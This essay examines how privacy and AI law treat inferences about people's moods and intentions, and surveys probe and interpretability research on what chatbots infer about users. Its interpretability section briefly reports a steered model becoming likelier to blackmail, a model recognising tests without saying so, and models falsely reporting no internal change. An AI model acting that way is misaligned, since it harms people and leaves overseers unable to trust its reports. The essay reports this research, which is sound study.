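The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, has a simpler rule for adverts, which doesn't require anyone to prove manipulation or harm. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, online platforms may not show users adverts based on profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data.

Consent does not lift the DSA's advertising ban. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, discusses the ban in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), published for consultation. Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising* reports the board's view that platforms cannot show such adverts even to users who explicitly agree. In this respect the DSA is stricter than the GDPR.

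But because the DSA borrows the GDPR's list, it leaves out the same mental states. A platform is not allowed to choose adverts for someone by inferring that they are depressed, but it may be able to do so by inferring that they are bored, angry or wanting to change jobs. LinkedIn changed its ad targeting after a complaint under the DSA, but EUbusiness notes that advertisers there can still use any personal data that is not on the list.

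The DSA also makes large platforms keep public archives of their adverts, which lets outsiders look for violations. In CDT's *Joint Statement against Xs Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025), civil society groups report that the archive of X, formerly Twitter, showed major brands and public and financial institutions targeting people by what appeared to be their politics, religion, sexual orientation or health. Employees have no similar archive for checking whether their employer analyses their messages.

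It is unclear whether the rule covers adverts in chatbots. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, and a chatbot that answers each user privately may not meet that definition. The rule applies more easily to a social network that shows adverts based on users' chats with its built-in assistant.

### US restrictions

California's AB 1883, mentioned earlier for its neural data rules, is the closest American equivalent to the EU's workplace ban. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (August 2026) reported that a bill on employers' use of brain data had cleared the Assembly. The article described sensors and algorithms that predict when people are most likely to be productive and when they should take a break.

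On 30 September, Governor Newsom signed several laws on AI at work, including limits on how employers use it to dismiss and monitor people (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Tech Times' *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws* (2026) lists limits on collecting neural data among the new laws, which strongly suggests that AB 1883 is one of them.

Reports differ on how much the law covers. A law firm's summary of the bill describes a ban on inferring employees' emotional states, which seems to include software that analyses emails. But the Associated Press describes the ban Newsom signed as one on predictions from biometric data. If the statute has that limit, California has left the same gap as the EU.

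Illinois has a ban without such a limit, but it covers a much narrower setting. A law of August 2025 forbids licensed therapists from letting AI detect emotions or mental states in therapy. A therapist therefore could not use software to search a patient's messages for signs of despair. This protects patients from the software's mistakes, but it could also deprive them of a useful warning.

### The four routes when the employer draws the inference

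Suppose the company in the running example is the woman's employer. It supplies the headband, watch and chatbot, and has bought her shopping records from a data broker. The table shows how the EU's ban on inferring emotions, as the Commission interprets it, would apply.

| Route | Low mood | Plan to resign |
|---|---|---|
| EEG headband | Banned | Banned, but the Act's wording leaves some doubt |
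| Smartwatch | Banned | Banned, but the Act's wording leaves some doubt |
| Shopping records | Not banned | Not banned |
| Chatbot messages | Banned only if the employer uses her typing rhythm | The same, with some doubt |

The ban may not cover inferring intentions, because Article 5 of the AI Act mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of emotion recognition also mentions intentions. The European Commission and the Dutch data protection authority say that the ban covers both. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the point unclear, and gives the example of software that detects from an employee's face in video calls that she intends to resign. It also notes that the Act does not distinguish moods from emotions. That matters less in the workplace, because the Commission would not let an employer use such systems even to detect depression.

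The employer might get around the ban on inferring emotions from smartwatch data by claiming to measure fatigue, which the Act does not treat as an emotion. A manager who reads that an employee has been tired for 14 days learns much the same as if the report had said "low mood".

The Act's separate ban on social scoring might protect her shopping records. It covers AI that evaluates people over a period of time based on their behaviour or inferred characteristics, and it does not require biometric data. One version applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. This could apply to an employer who scored her loyalty from her groceries and then refused her a promotion. Her messages to a chatbot at work come from the same setting as the promotion, so a regulator would probably have to show instead that the treatment was unjustified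 or disproportionate.

California's ban on collecting neural data should prevent the employer from using the headband to infer either her mood or her plan to resign. Whether the employer may infer her mood from her messages depends on the statute's final wording. Her plan to resign is not an emotional state, so the law probably allows the employer to infer it in the other three ways.

### Should the ban cover writing?

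The imbalance of power is at least as great for writing as for sensors. An employee might be able to refuse to wear a headband, but she can hardly refuse to write emails, and her employer already stores them. Reliability is also a concern, because researchers have little evidence that models can detect feelings people have not expressed. An employer who scanned every email might wrongly label many contented employees as unhappy.

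Customer service would lose little, since the existing ban does not protect customers. A company could still use AI to find the angriest complaints and answer them first. The same emails may contain replies from staff, but the European Commission has already addressed a similar problem with security cameras. A system that is not aimed at employees stays outside the ban even if it sometimes picks up their emotions, as long as the company takes precautions and the employees are not disadvantaged as a result.

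Accessibility tools would be harder to accommodate. An autistic employee might ask a writing assistant whether her manager's email sounds annoyed. The assistant would be inferring a worker's emotion from text, so she might have to rely on the medical exception to use it. An ordinary writing assistant is not a certified medical device, so her employer might well block it.

A literal ban on inferring emotions from text would also make ordinary conversation with AI difficult. If an employee tells an assistant "this is the third time I've asked", a good reply takes her frustration into account. Under such a ban, employers would have to either supply assistants that ignored tone or not supply them.

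A legislature could avoid most of these problems by regulating who receives the conclusion. The Commission's call-centre example already does this. It allows employees' voices to be analysed for training if the results do not reach the people responsible for personnel decisions. A wider rule could forbid employers to obtain or use AI-generated conclusions about an identifiable worker's emotions, whatever data the AI used. The assistant could then soften its reply and the autistic employee could get her answer, but a manager could not request a list of discontented staff.

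A workplace ban would need an exception for investigating complaints, since a company that suspects bullying may have to search thousands of messages for hostility. The ban would also be hard to enforce against a manager who pastes one email into a chatbot and asks whether the writer is unhappy. Software that monitors a whole workforce affects far more people and would be easier for regulators to find. The ban would also have to cover inferences about intentions, or employers could use the same software to predict who is about to leave.

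## When a weak inference should count as sensitive data

Suppose software estimates that an employee has a 16% chance of being depressed, compared with an average of 2% among her colleagues. She is probably not depressed, but a manager who saw the score might treat her differently. Any law that covers inferences needs a rule for whether a guess like this counts as sensitive data. Counting every faint clue would make nearly all personal data sensitive, but requiring strong evidence would leave companies free to act on weak guesses.

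### Solove's dilemma

In his October 2026 essay on AI inference, Solove argues that privacy laws are "in a bind" whether or not they cover inferences. If a law doesn't cover them, companies can easily evade its list of sensitive data. A shop barred from asking customers about their religion can estimate it from their groceries and addresses. If the law does cover inferences, groceries and addresses become religious data, and the sensitive categories "can swallow up everything", as Solove wrote in his 2024 article. The shop might then need explicit consent to keep a delivery list.

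People already make some of the inferences he describes, if crudely, such as guessing someone's race from where they live. Others depend on patterns that no person would notice, and these are harder for a legislature to deal with because nobody can list them in advance. A shop's records of lotion purchases might look harmless for years until a new model finds signs of a disease in them. Under a rule that classifies data by what it can reveal, the records would then become health data, even though the shop had done nothing new.

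Solove cites an overview of 327 studies in which researchers inferred attributes such as income, health, religion and sexual orientation. This is good evidence that evasion is easy, at least for a company that can tolerate mistakes. It is weaker evidence for treating nearly all data as sensitive, because a list of attributes does not show how often the researchers were right about a particular person. Solove also mentions a study that inferred drug use from Facebook Likes with "65% accuracy", which may be the AUC of 0.65 from the study described earlier. It is far from clear that such a weak inference should make everyone's Likes sensitive.

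Some scholars would nevertheless set the threshold very low. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025), an article on the automated auctions that sell online advertising space, sets out an argument for treating web histories as sensitive data because they can be expected to reveal sensitive facts. A leaked web history could do much the same damage as an openly sensitive file. The argument is good for browsing, which often includes visits to pages about illnesses, but less convincing for a grocery list, which may contain one weak clue among hundreds of ordinary items.

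### Can AI infer everything from everything?

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Severin Engelmann and Helen Nissenbaum dispute the premise that AI can infer "everything from everything", and cite Solove's 2024 article as an example of this belief. They use "privacy nihilism" to mean giving up on categories of data because of that belief. They note that government databases in the 1970s and 1980s and state surveillance in the 2000s raised similar fears, and that data protection law kept its categories both times.

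Engelmann and Nissenbaum's main objection is that many impressive results come from what they call conceptual overfitting. Developers take a complex concept, such as depression or political orientation, and fit it to whatever data they have, even if that data represents the concept badly or is unrelated to it. Engelmann and Nissenbaum find this habit at three stages of building a model.

The first is data collection. They compare developers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because the light is better there. To predict political orientation, for example, developers collect Likes, numbers of friends and anything else available from social media users who have stated their party. The model learns what those users have in common and then classifies people who never stated a party. Nobody has to explain beforehand why someone's number of friends would help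 predict their politics.

The second stage is producing the ground truth, the labels used to train and test a model. When a company wants photos labelled by race, it typically gives workers a fixed list of categories. The workers often disagree, and the company usually settles the label by majority vote. The dataset contains one "correct" answer for each photo, however divided the workers were.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum's most detailed example is a 2017 study of depression and Instagram photos. The researchers paid online workers to complete a clinically validated depression questionnaire and classified them as depressed or healthy from their answers. They trained a model to distinguish the two groups by the colours in their photos, and reported finding markers of depression. A clinician would use such a questionnaire alongside interviews, a medical history and physical examinations. Engelmann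 and Nissenbaum doubt that a model trained on questionnaire scores and colours captures what a clinician means by depression.

Some developers build one inference on another, which Engelmann and Nissenbaum call "proxy hopping". In a 2016 study, researchers used a phone's motion sensor to infer how someone was moving, then inferred the person's emotions from the movement. Errors can accumulate. If the first step is right 80% of the time, and the second is right 80% of the time when the first is, both are right only 64% of the time.

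The third stage is evaluation. Developers treat a higher accuracy score as better, but Engelmann and Nissenbaum write that nobody, themselves included, seems able to say how high is high enough. The cut-off for classifying someone can also be arbitrary. If a model gives someone an 80% probability of being depressed, that person counts as depressed with a cut-off of 79% and as healthy with a cut-off of 81%. The people who publish the scores often benefit from good ones, and researchers rarely test their models beyond datasets they chose themselves.

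Nobody has a database of moods comparable to the one used to train AlphaFold, the AI model that predicts protein structures. More than 50,000 biologists had contributed carefully labelled structures to that database since 1971.

These are good reasons to distrust a headline accuracy figure, but they don't show how often inferences fail in practice. Engelmann and Nissenbaum examine a few well-known studies and don't retest any models. A model can also predict well when nobody can explain why. They themselves mention insurers that set premiums partly by credit score, and an insurer can profit from that correlation without a theory of how debt affects driving.

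Their criticism is also weaker for language models that read what people write. Someone who tells a chatbot "I haven't seen the point of getting up since March" has given it the kind of evidence a psychiatrist would use. The colours of her holiday photos and her requests for recipes at three in the morning are weaker evidence.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede that AI seriously undermines rules based only on the type of data. They consider adding more types to the protected list, as the US did with Social Security numbers, a "stopgap" at most. They would also regulate who sends and receives information and on what terms, as HIPAA already does in part. They agree with Solove that the type of data is not enough on its own, but they don't accept that it has become useless. If inferences vary as much in quality as they say, a legislature can keep a category of sensitive data, provided it can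 decide which inferences belong in it.

### A 90% detector that is usually wrong

A model that performs well in tests can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a supermarket uses software to look for a health condition among 1,000 customers, 20 of whom have it. The software flags 90% of the people who have the condition (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

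It correctly flags 18 of the 20 customers who have the condition, but it also flags 98 (10%) of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 customers it flags, or about 16%, have the condition. The table compares this with a group in which 200 people in 1,000 have the condition, as might be true of the users of a mental health app.

| | 2% have the condition | 20% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 18 | 180 |
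| Missed | 2 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 98 | 80 |
| Correctly cleared | 882 | 720 |
| Share of flagged people who have the condition | 18 of 116 (16%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |

The general formula is:

share = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of a group that has the condition. In both groups, 90% of the software's answers are correct, but a flag is usually wrong in the supermarket and usually right in the app. Specificity would have to rise to about 98%, with the same sensitivity, for half of the supermarket's flags to be correct.

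A flag that is usually wrong can still be valuable to a company, because a flagged customer is nearly eight times as likely to have the condition as the average customer. An advertiser selling a treatment would want the list of 116 names. An insurer could profit by charging everyone on the list more, and 98 of them would then be paying for an illness they did not have.

Weak inferences can also become stronger when combined. Suppose the supermarket checks the 116 flagged people with a second detector that is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes. On average, it would flag about 16 of the 18 people with the condition and 10 of the 98 without it, so about 62% of those flagged twice would have the condition. Two detectors that use the same purchases would probably share many mistakes, so the supermarket would learn more by buying a different kind of data. A law that exempts each weak inference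 could therefore fail to cover the strong one that a company builds from them.

### What counts as the right answer?

The supermarket example assumes that somebody knows which 20 customers have the condition. For mental states and mental health, researchers usually have to choose between self-reports, readers' labels and diagnoses, which measure different things. For example, a man might write in a questionnaire that he is coping well, while readers find his messages bleak and a psychiatrist who interviews him diagnoses depression. A model that calls him healthy would be right if checked against the questionnaire, but wrong if checked against the readers' labels or the diagnosis.

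Self-reports depend on what people are able and willing to say about themselves, and labels assigned by readers record a stranger's impression of what someone wrote. A diagnosis is better evidence of an illness, but only people who have seen a clinician have one. If researchers take their labels from medical records, they will count everyone with undiagnosed depression as healthy, and when a model correctly identifies one of these people, its answer will be scored as an error.

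A model can look much more accurate than it is when researchers test it against a questionnaire instead of a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Suppose a depression questionnaire has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity compared with a psychiatrist's diagnosis, and 2% of the participants are depressed. A model that reproduced the questionnaire's results perfectly would score 100%, but a psychiatrist would agree with only 16% of its positive results, for the same reason as in the supermarket example.

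Inferences about emotions are even harder to check, because there may be no agreed test for them. Someone may sincerely deny that she is jealous of a colleague and realise a month later that she was. Her pulse would not show whether she was jealous, since it rises with excitement as well as with fear. If a company advertises 90% accuracy at detecting jealousy, the number means little until it explains who decided which people were jealous.

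The GDPR and India's data protection law both require accuracy, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this duty covers inferences as well as recorded facts. But neither law explains how to show that an inference is inaccurate. In a dispute about a customer's past mood, the only evidence may be the company's model output and the customer's own account. A legislature could make the customer's account decisive. Some people would lie, but deleting a true record that a customer was angry would rarely do a shop much harm.

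The lack of agreed labels also makes it hard to test whether a dataset is sensitive. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) suggests a test for companies that want to reuse data for a new purpose. They could build a predictor for each category of sensitive data and check whether the new processing makes its predictions more accurate. The proposal assumes high-quality ground truth, which people might donate or report themselves. A shop would therefore need some customers' diagnoses and religions to find out whether its sales records reveal them, and for moods it would again have to rely on self-reports.

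### Does a false inference invade privacy?

On one view, a company that wrongly concludes that a customer is depressed has misjudged her but has not invaded her privacy, because it has learned nothing true about her mind. Similarly, a neighbour who invents a rumour about her wrongs her without spying on her. On this view, the 18 supermarket customers with the condition have lost some privacy, while the 98 without it have a complaint about accuracy or fairness. The law could then forbid decisions based on poor evidence and let those 98 correct their records, without treating the false inferences as sensitive data.

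The opposing view is that privacy protects people from being examined as well as from being found out. On this view, a burglar who reads a diary violates its owner's privacy even if he misunderstands it. Likewise, the supermarket intruded on all 1,000 customers when it searched their purchases for signs of illness, including the 884 it cleared.

Both views are partly right, and how far each applies depends on how accurate the inference is. If a company labelled customers "anxious" at random, it would misjudge many of them without examining anyone. A poor model that analyses people's photos misjudges some people and exposes the mental states of others. As models improve, they expose more people and make fewer misjudgements.

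The second view gives the better rule for deciding which data to protect. If only true inferences were sensitive, a company drawing an inference could not tell whether the rule applied. A customer who complained would have to prove that she had the condition, perhaps in open court. The Court of Justice avoided this problem when it held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. Whether an inference is true still matters for remedies, because a right to correction helps only the 98 people whom the software wrongly flagged.

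American courts are less receptive to either complaint. According to *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026), they struggle to see harm in an inference that a company never disclosed, even if it is accurate. One case it cites, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), involved false inferences. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals because their first and last names were the same. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue for damages over the false label. The other 6,332 had the same label in their files, but the Court did not consider that a concrete harm.

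### Four possible thresholds

A legislature that wants to cover inferences without making all data sensitive could add a condition based on what the company intends, how likely the inference is to be true, how accurate the method is, or whether anyone uses the result. The table applies each condition to the supermarket's 116 flags.

| Threshold | Are the flags health data? | What the threshold lets through |
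|---|---|---|
| Intention: the company is trying to infer the condition | Yes | Clues that the company holds for other reasons, even if someone else could exploit them |
| Likelihood: the person probably has the condition | No, because each flag has only a 16% chance of being right | Most flags for rare conditions |
| Accuracy: the method meets a set standard in tests | Depends on the standard and the labels | Bad models, and models that nobody has tested |
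| Actual use: someone acts on the inference | Only once someone acts on it | Raw records and stored scores that nobody has used yet |

The test in the British guidance is whether a company intends to draw the inference, and this works well for weak inferences. The supermarket set out to find ill customers, so it needs consent or another exception however bad its software is, and nobody has to establish who is really ill. But a company may exploit an inference it never intended to draw. In the earlier example, an advertising system learns that people who write to a chatbot at three in the morning are more likely to buy chocolates.

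The law could not require certainty before treating an inference as sensitive data. Holder (2020) points out in *The Legal Status of Inferences* that no organisation can ever be completely certain that an inference is true. If the threshold were a 50% likelihood, the same software's flags would be health data in the mental health app and ordinary data in the supermarket. People with rare conditions would often get the least protection, even though those may be the conditions they most want to hide. The threshold would also cover too much. In a town where 60% of people are Catholic, every address would count as sensitive data because its resident is probably Catholic.

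A better version would compare the inference with what one could guess without the person's data. An address in the Catholic town would then be sensitive only if residents there were much more likely to be Catholic than people in the law's chosen comparison group, such as the national population. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025), a paper on anonymised data, proposes a related idea called "baseline inference", a level of inference that a dataset can allow and still count as anonymous. It cites in support a 2014 opinion in which the EU's data protection authorities accepted that a merely probabilistic inference need not break anonymity. They did not explain when an inference stops being merely probabilistic, and a law on sensitive data would have to choose that point. A rule that required a fivefold increase in probability would cover the supermarket's flags,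 which raise the probability from 2% to 16%, but not the app's more reliable flags, which raise it from 20% to 69%.

Accuracy is the worst of the four as a condition for protection. Companies with bad models would escape the rules, although their models misjudge the most people, and a company could avoid the rules by never testing its model. Engelmann and Nissenbaum's criticisms apply fully here, since the company would often choose the labels, test data and cut-off. Accuracy makes more sense as a condition for permission, as in Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences, because a bad model would then count against the company.

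A test of actual use also avoids having to decide whether an inference is true. India's law comes close to such a test, because its accuracy duty covers personal data that is likely to be used for a decision affecting the person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that this approach suits inferences better than a rule based on where the data came from. The drawback is that extra protection starts only when an inference is used. The supermarket could keep its 116 flags for years before then, and a hacker could steal them.

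Colorado reduces that risk with a deadline. Its privacy law has a separate category of "sensitive data inferences", and IAPP's *Privacy by proxy* gives the example of a company inferring someone's religion from location data that shows a visit to a mosque. The company must normally delete such an inference within hours. A short deadline helps even if the inference is wrong, perhaps because the visitor was a tourist or an electrician. But the company could make the inference again if it kept the location data.

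The most workable rule would probably treat an inference as sensitive once a company deliberately draws it or acts on it, however weak the evidence. That would cover the supermarket's flags from the start, and it could cover the chocolate adverts if a regulator showed that the system was treating people in low moods differently. The shop's delivery list would stay ordinary data as long as the shop used it only for deliveries. Large collections such as web histories would still need strong security, because a thief can analyse them whatever the company's reason for keeping them.

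Under this combined rule, the inference that the woman in the running example is in a low mood would count as sensitive data if it indicated something about her health, even if the chatbot company had based it only on what time she asked for recipes. Her plan to resign would still get no extra protection, however strong the evidence, because the threshold doesn't change which facts are on the protected list.

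Solove could fairly reply that anyone who bases the rule on intention and use has already accepted much of his argument, since the same address may be sensitive when one company holds it and ordinary when another does. But the legislature would still need a list of protected facts to specify which inferences trigger the rule.

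## Whether a rule can reach an inference made inside a model

A rule that applies once a company deliberately draws an inference will work only if someone can find out that it did. That is fairly easy when a chatbot saves "low mood" to a user's profile, but much harder when it only replies more gently, because there may be no record of the inference. Researchers can read some of what a model represents internally, but they can't reliably tell whether it inferred a particular user's mood. When there is no record, regulators would learn more by testing whether the system treats people differently.

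### Four places where an inference may exist

Suppose the woman in the running example asks a chatbot for a quick recipe at three in the morning, and the system infers that she is in a low mood. The inference could exist in any of these places:

- a stored profile or memory, where an entry such as "has been feeling low" stays until someone deletes it;
- a hidden label, such as "mood: low, 0.7", which the chatbot's software sends to another system, perhaps one that chooses adverts;
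- the model's written reasoning, which many models produce before they answer and which users may not see in full;
- the model's internal activity while it composes the reply, which may make the reply gentler without ever producing a statement about her.

Engineers can search profiles, labels and written reasoning for words like "sad", but they can't search a model's internal activity this way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a model turns the user's words into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces its own words. Usually no single number stands for sadness, so researchers look for patterns across thousands of numbers.

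### How researchers probe a model

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the user from these numbers. To build one, researchers collect conversations with users whose age, for example, they already know. They run the model on each conversation, record its activations at a chosen point, and train the probe to tell older users from younger ones. A simple probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

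Here h is the list of activations, w and b are the weights the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new conversations, the activations contain information about age.

The best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, is *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers probed Llama-2-Chat, an early open-weight chatbot from Meta, for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They trained the probes on conversations in which language models played the users, and reported accuracies of 94% to 98%.

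They then displayed the probes' readings beside the chat in a dashboard called TalkTuner. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes how the readings shift as someone types. A greeting such as "Hi, how are you?" might move the estimated age from child to adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might move it to older adult. Users could also change the estimates. The software then altered the model's activations to match, which changed the chatbot's answers.

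Nineteen people tried the system. After six turns of conversation, the readings were right 78% of the time, though less often for women. Participants liked seeing the readings, which helped them notice biased answers.

### What an accurate probe proves

In a talk about the dashboard, Viégas (2024) asked whether such a probe detects attributes of users or "merely the attributes of their words". If someone writes that she owns a Rolls-Royce, the probe predicts that she is wealthy, but it may only be responding to the name of an expensive car. A mood probe could similarly respond to the word "miserable" in a complaint about the weather.

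In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested this objection by training a simple classifier on the text of the same conversations, using only counts of short sequences of letters and words and nothing from inside the model. Its accuracy was 92% to 98%, about the same as the probes'. The role-played users had been written to reveal their attributes, so almost any method could detect those attributes. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can "neither establish nor rule out" that the model represents its user's attributes.

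He suggests measuring how much of the available improvement over a simple method a probe achieves:

share = (probe's score − simple method's score) / (best possible score − simple method's score)

Probes for whether a statement is true do much better on this measure. Researchers trained them on statements comparing numbers, and they reached 97% accuracy when tested on Spanish–English translations. A word-counting classifier trained the same way scored 49%, about chance. The share is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%. A convincing mood probe would have to pass a similar test. For instance, it could be trained on messages from people who openly describe sadness, then tested on whether it detects sadness in messages with quite different wording.

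Inferring people's attributes is also harder from real conversations than from role-played ones. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from people who had reported their own attributes. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, to infer seven attributes from single conversations. It did better than always guessing the largest group on only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. Probes of two smaller models usually did better than simple guessing, but their F1 scores peaked at around 0.4 when distinguishing all the groups and around 0.7 when distinguishing two groups of equal size.

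Zaman and Garimella's model did better, but it had people's complete ChatGPT histories, which contain many more clues than one conversation.

Even a probe that detects more than words does not prove that the model uses the information. According to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), an accurate probe for emotions shows that information about them is present, but not that changing it would change what the model writes. Researchers test for that effect by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern in the activations and observing the output. In *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025), steering reliably changed the emotional tone of the text. But successful steering shows only that a pattern can influence a reply, not that it influenced the reply a particular user received.

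### Emotions inside Claude

The most detailed study of emotions is by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, from the AI company Anthropic. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To find a pattern characteristic of each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed some unrelated variation from each pattern.

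Their evidence that these patterns reflect more than words is better than the evidence from the dashboard. In one test, a user writes that she has taken Tylenol, feels great and wants more. When the researchers raised only the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the pattern for terror became stronger. A classifier that counted emotional words would have missed the difference.

The same test shows why such a reading is poor evidence of someone's mood. The user says she feels great, but the pattern reflects the danger she is in. A regulator who found "terrified" in the activations would be wrong to treat it as the model's conclusion about her feelings.

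Sofroniew and colleagues found separate patterns inside the model for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, but no lasting record of any one person's emotional state. The patterns mostly follow the passage the model is processing, and the model can look back at earlier words when needed. A regulator is therefore unlikely to find a single place in the model that stores the user's current mood.

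The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise emotions that a character hides. It chose the right emotion from 15 options in 76% of cases, compared with about 7% by chance. But each dialogue came with an introduction describing the character's emotion, so the information was already in the text. In ordinary documents, the classifier responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. These results are not evidence that a model can detect sadness in someone who asks only for recipes.

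When the researchers steered an earlier version of the model by strengthening its pattern for desperation, it became more likely to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. That experiment concerned the model's own decisions. They also found that when a user asks about an anniversary party, the pattern for happiness just before the reply is weaker if she has first said her marriage has been "hard" lately than if she has said it has been "good". This fits the idea that the model adjusts its reply to her situation, but she had described that situation herself.

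### Translating activations into words

A probe can look only for attributes that researchers chose in advance. Newer methods describe activations in ordinary language, which could help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained decoders to extract what a model has inferred about its user. Their example is a model that infers a user is paranoid and then reinforces their unfounded fears. The decoders worked better than asking the model directly, and also predicted how the model's behaviour changed when the researchers edited its activations.

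*Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models that answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, on a model trained to keep the user's gender secret, the oracle outperformed other methods that rely on access to the model's internals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates explanations of activations without labelled examples.

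These tools can reveal things that a model's written output leaves out. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that the autoencoders found signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, although its output did not show this. A log of written reasoning could likewise omit an inference about a user's mood.

But an auditor can't treat a blank result as proof that the model made no inference. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle can develop blind spots for particular concepts during further training. A company that trained its own oracle might get a blank result because the oracle had stopped detecting moods.

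Asking the chatbot what it has inferred is no better. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers strengthened a pattern for pain in three models and asked them whether anything had changed. In 78% to 100% of reports, the models said that nothing had changed, although another model could recognise the emotion in their other answers. The experiment concerned the models' own states, so it is only indirect evidence about inferences they make about users, but a chatbot's assurance that it has not inferred someone's mood should still carry little weight.

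### Can people prevent the inference themselves?

If outsiders can't reliably detect an inference, people might try to withhold the clues behind it. The survey by Wang, Taft and colleagues, mentioned earlier, suggests most would struggle. Each participant read four short texts and rated how likely a language model was to infer each attribute. The researchers then revealed the one attribute a model could infer, asked how concerned the participant would be about including the text in a chat, and asked the participant to rewrite the text to hide that attribute.

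Participants identified the right attribute 48% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 40% of the time, because two of the five possible ratings counted as "likely". More than 60% noticed when a text revealed location or relationship status, but only 21% noticed when it revealed occupation. They also saw risks that weren't there, so someone trying to be careful might remove harmless details and leave the revealing ones.

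When Wang and colleagues ran the rewritten texts through a model again, only 28% of the rewrites had worked. ChatGPT's rewrites worked 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, produced rewrites that worked 24% of the time when it used placeholders and 12% when it made the details more general, counting only the texts where it found something to change.

Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. A taxi driver, for example, wrote that people respected him "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still revealed the job, while ChatGPT removed the driving. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, compared with 67% for making a detail more general and 71% for adding ambiguity. The researchers chose the sample to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so the true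 success rates are probably lower, but the comparison between strategies is still useful.

The participants rewrote synthetic comments by strangers. People may be better at spotting clues in their own messages, since they know what they want to hide. But the participants knew from the survey that there were clues to find, and people get no such warning during an ordinary chat. The survey also didn't cover moods or intentions.

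### An automatic defence

In a February 2026 paper on attribute inference, Yan and colleagues tested whether software could do this better. Users apply the two-part defence before posting a text.

The first part rewrites the text. A language model acts as the attacker, guesses an attribute and explains step by step which phrases led to the guess. The software also measures which words another model gives the most attention when making such a guess. A language model then edits the revealing passages, and the process repeats for up to five rounds.

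The second part adds a string of characters that makes the attacker's model refuse to guess. The software changes the string at random and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize". This requires the probabilities the model assigns to each word, so the researchers used the method only against open-weight models.

The table gives the accuracy of four attacking models on synthetic comments when GPT-4o did the rewriting.

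| Attacking model | No defence | Rewriting | Rewriting and added string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 27% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 24% | Not tested |

The last column makes the defence look stronger than it is, because many of the failures are refusals. An attacker who guessed at random whenever the model refused would be right about 14% of the time against Llama 2 and 13% against Llama 3.1. An attacker who suspects the trick can do better by altering the text first. With the string as the only defence, cutting off the end of the text raised Llama 2's accuracy from 2% to 27%, and having GPT-4o clean up the text raised Llama 3.1's from 0% to 34%.

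Rewriting is therefore the more dependable part, but it works better for some attributes than for others. It cut a larger Llama 2 model's accuracy at inferring location from 74% to 7%, but cut its accuracy at inferring income only from 51% to 41%, partly because there are few income brackets to choose from.

Rewriting also makes the text less useful. A language model scored the rewritten texts on meaning, readability and faithfulness, giving 87 out of 100 to GPT-4o's edits and 81 to GPT-3.5's. Such scores can miss important losses. In one example, a man in Montreal recalls his teenage love of James Bond films, and the rewrite changes him to "a person in a city" who liked "famous movies". That may be acceptable in a forum post, but a chatbot asked to recommend similar films would need to know which films he liked.

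The defence suits moods even less well. The tests covered only demographic attributes. A person who wants help with her sadness can't hide it from the chatbot she is asking. Rewriting a message also doesn't change when it was sent, which was the main clue to the woman's low mood. And if she uses GPT-4o to hide personal details from other companies, she has to send the original text to OpenAI.

### What a regulator could check

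These limits leave most of the responsibility with companies and regulators. What a regulator can verify depends on where the inference exists.

| Place | What a regulator could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Stored profile or memory | Whether entries about moods exist, and whether the company deletes them on time | Whether copies survive elsewhere |
| Hidden label | Which labels the software creates and which systems receive them | What a vague label such as "segment 14" means |
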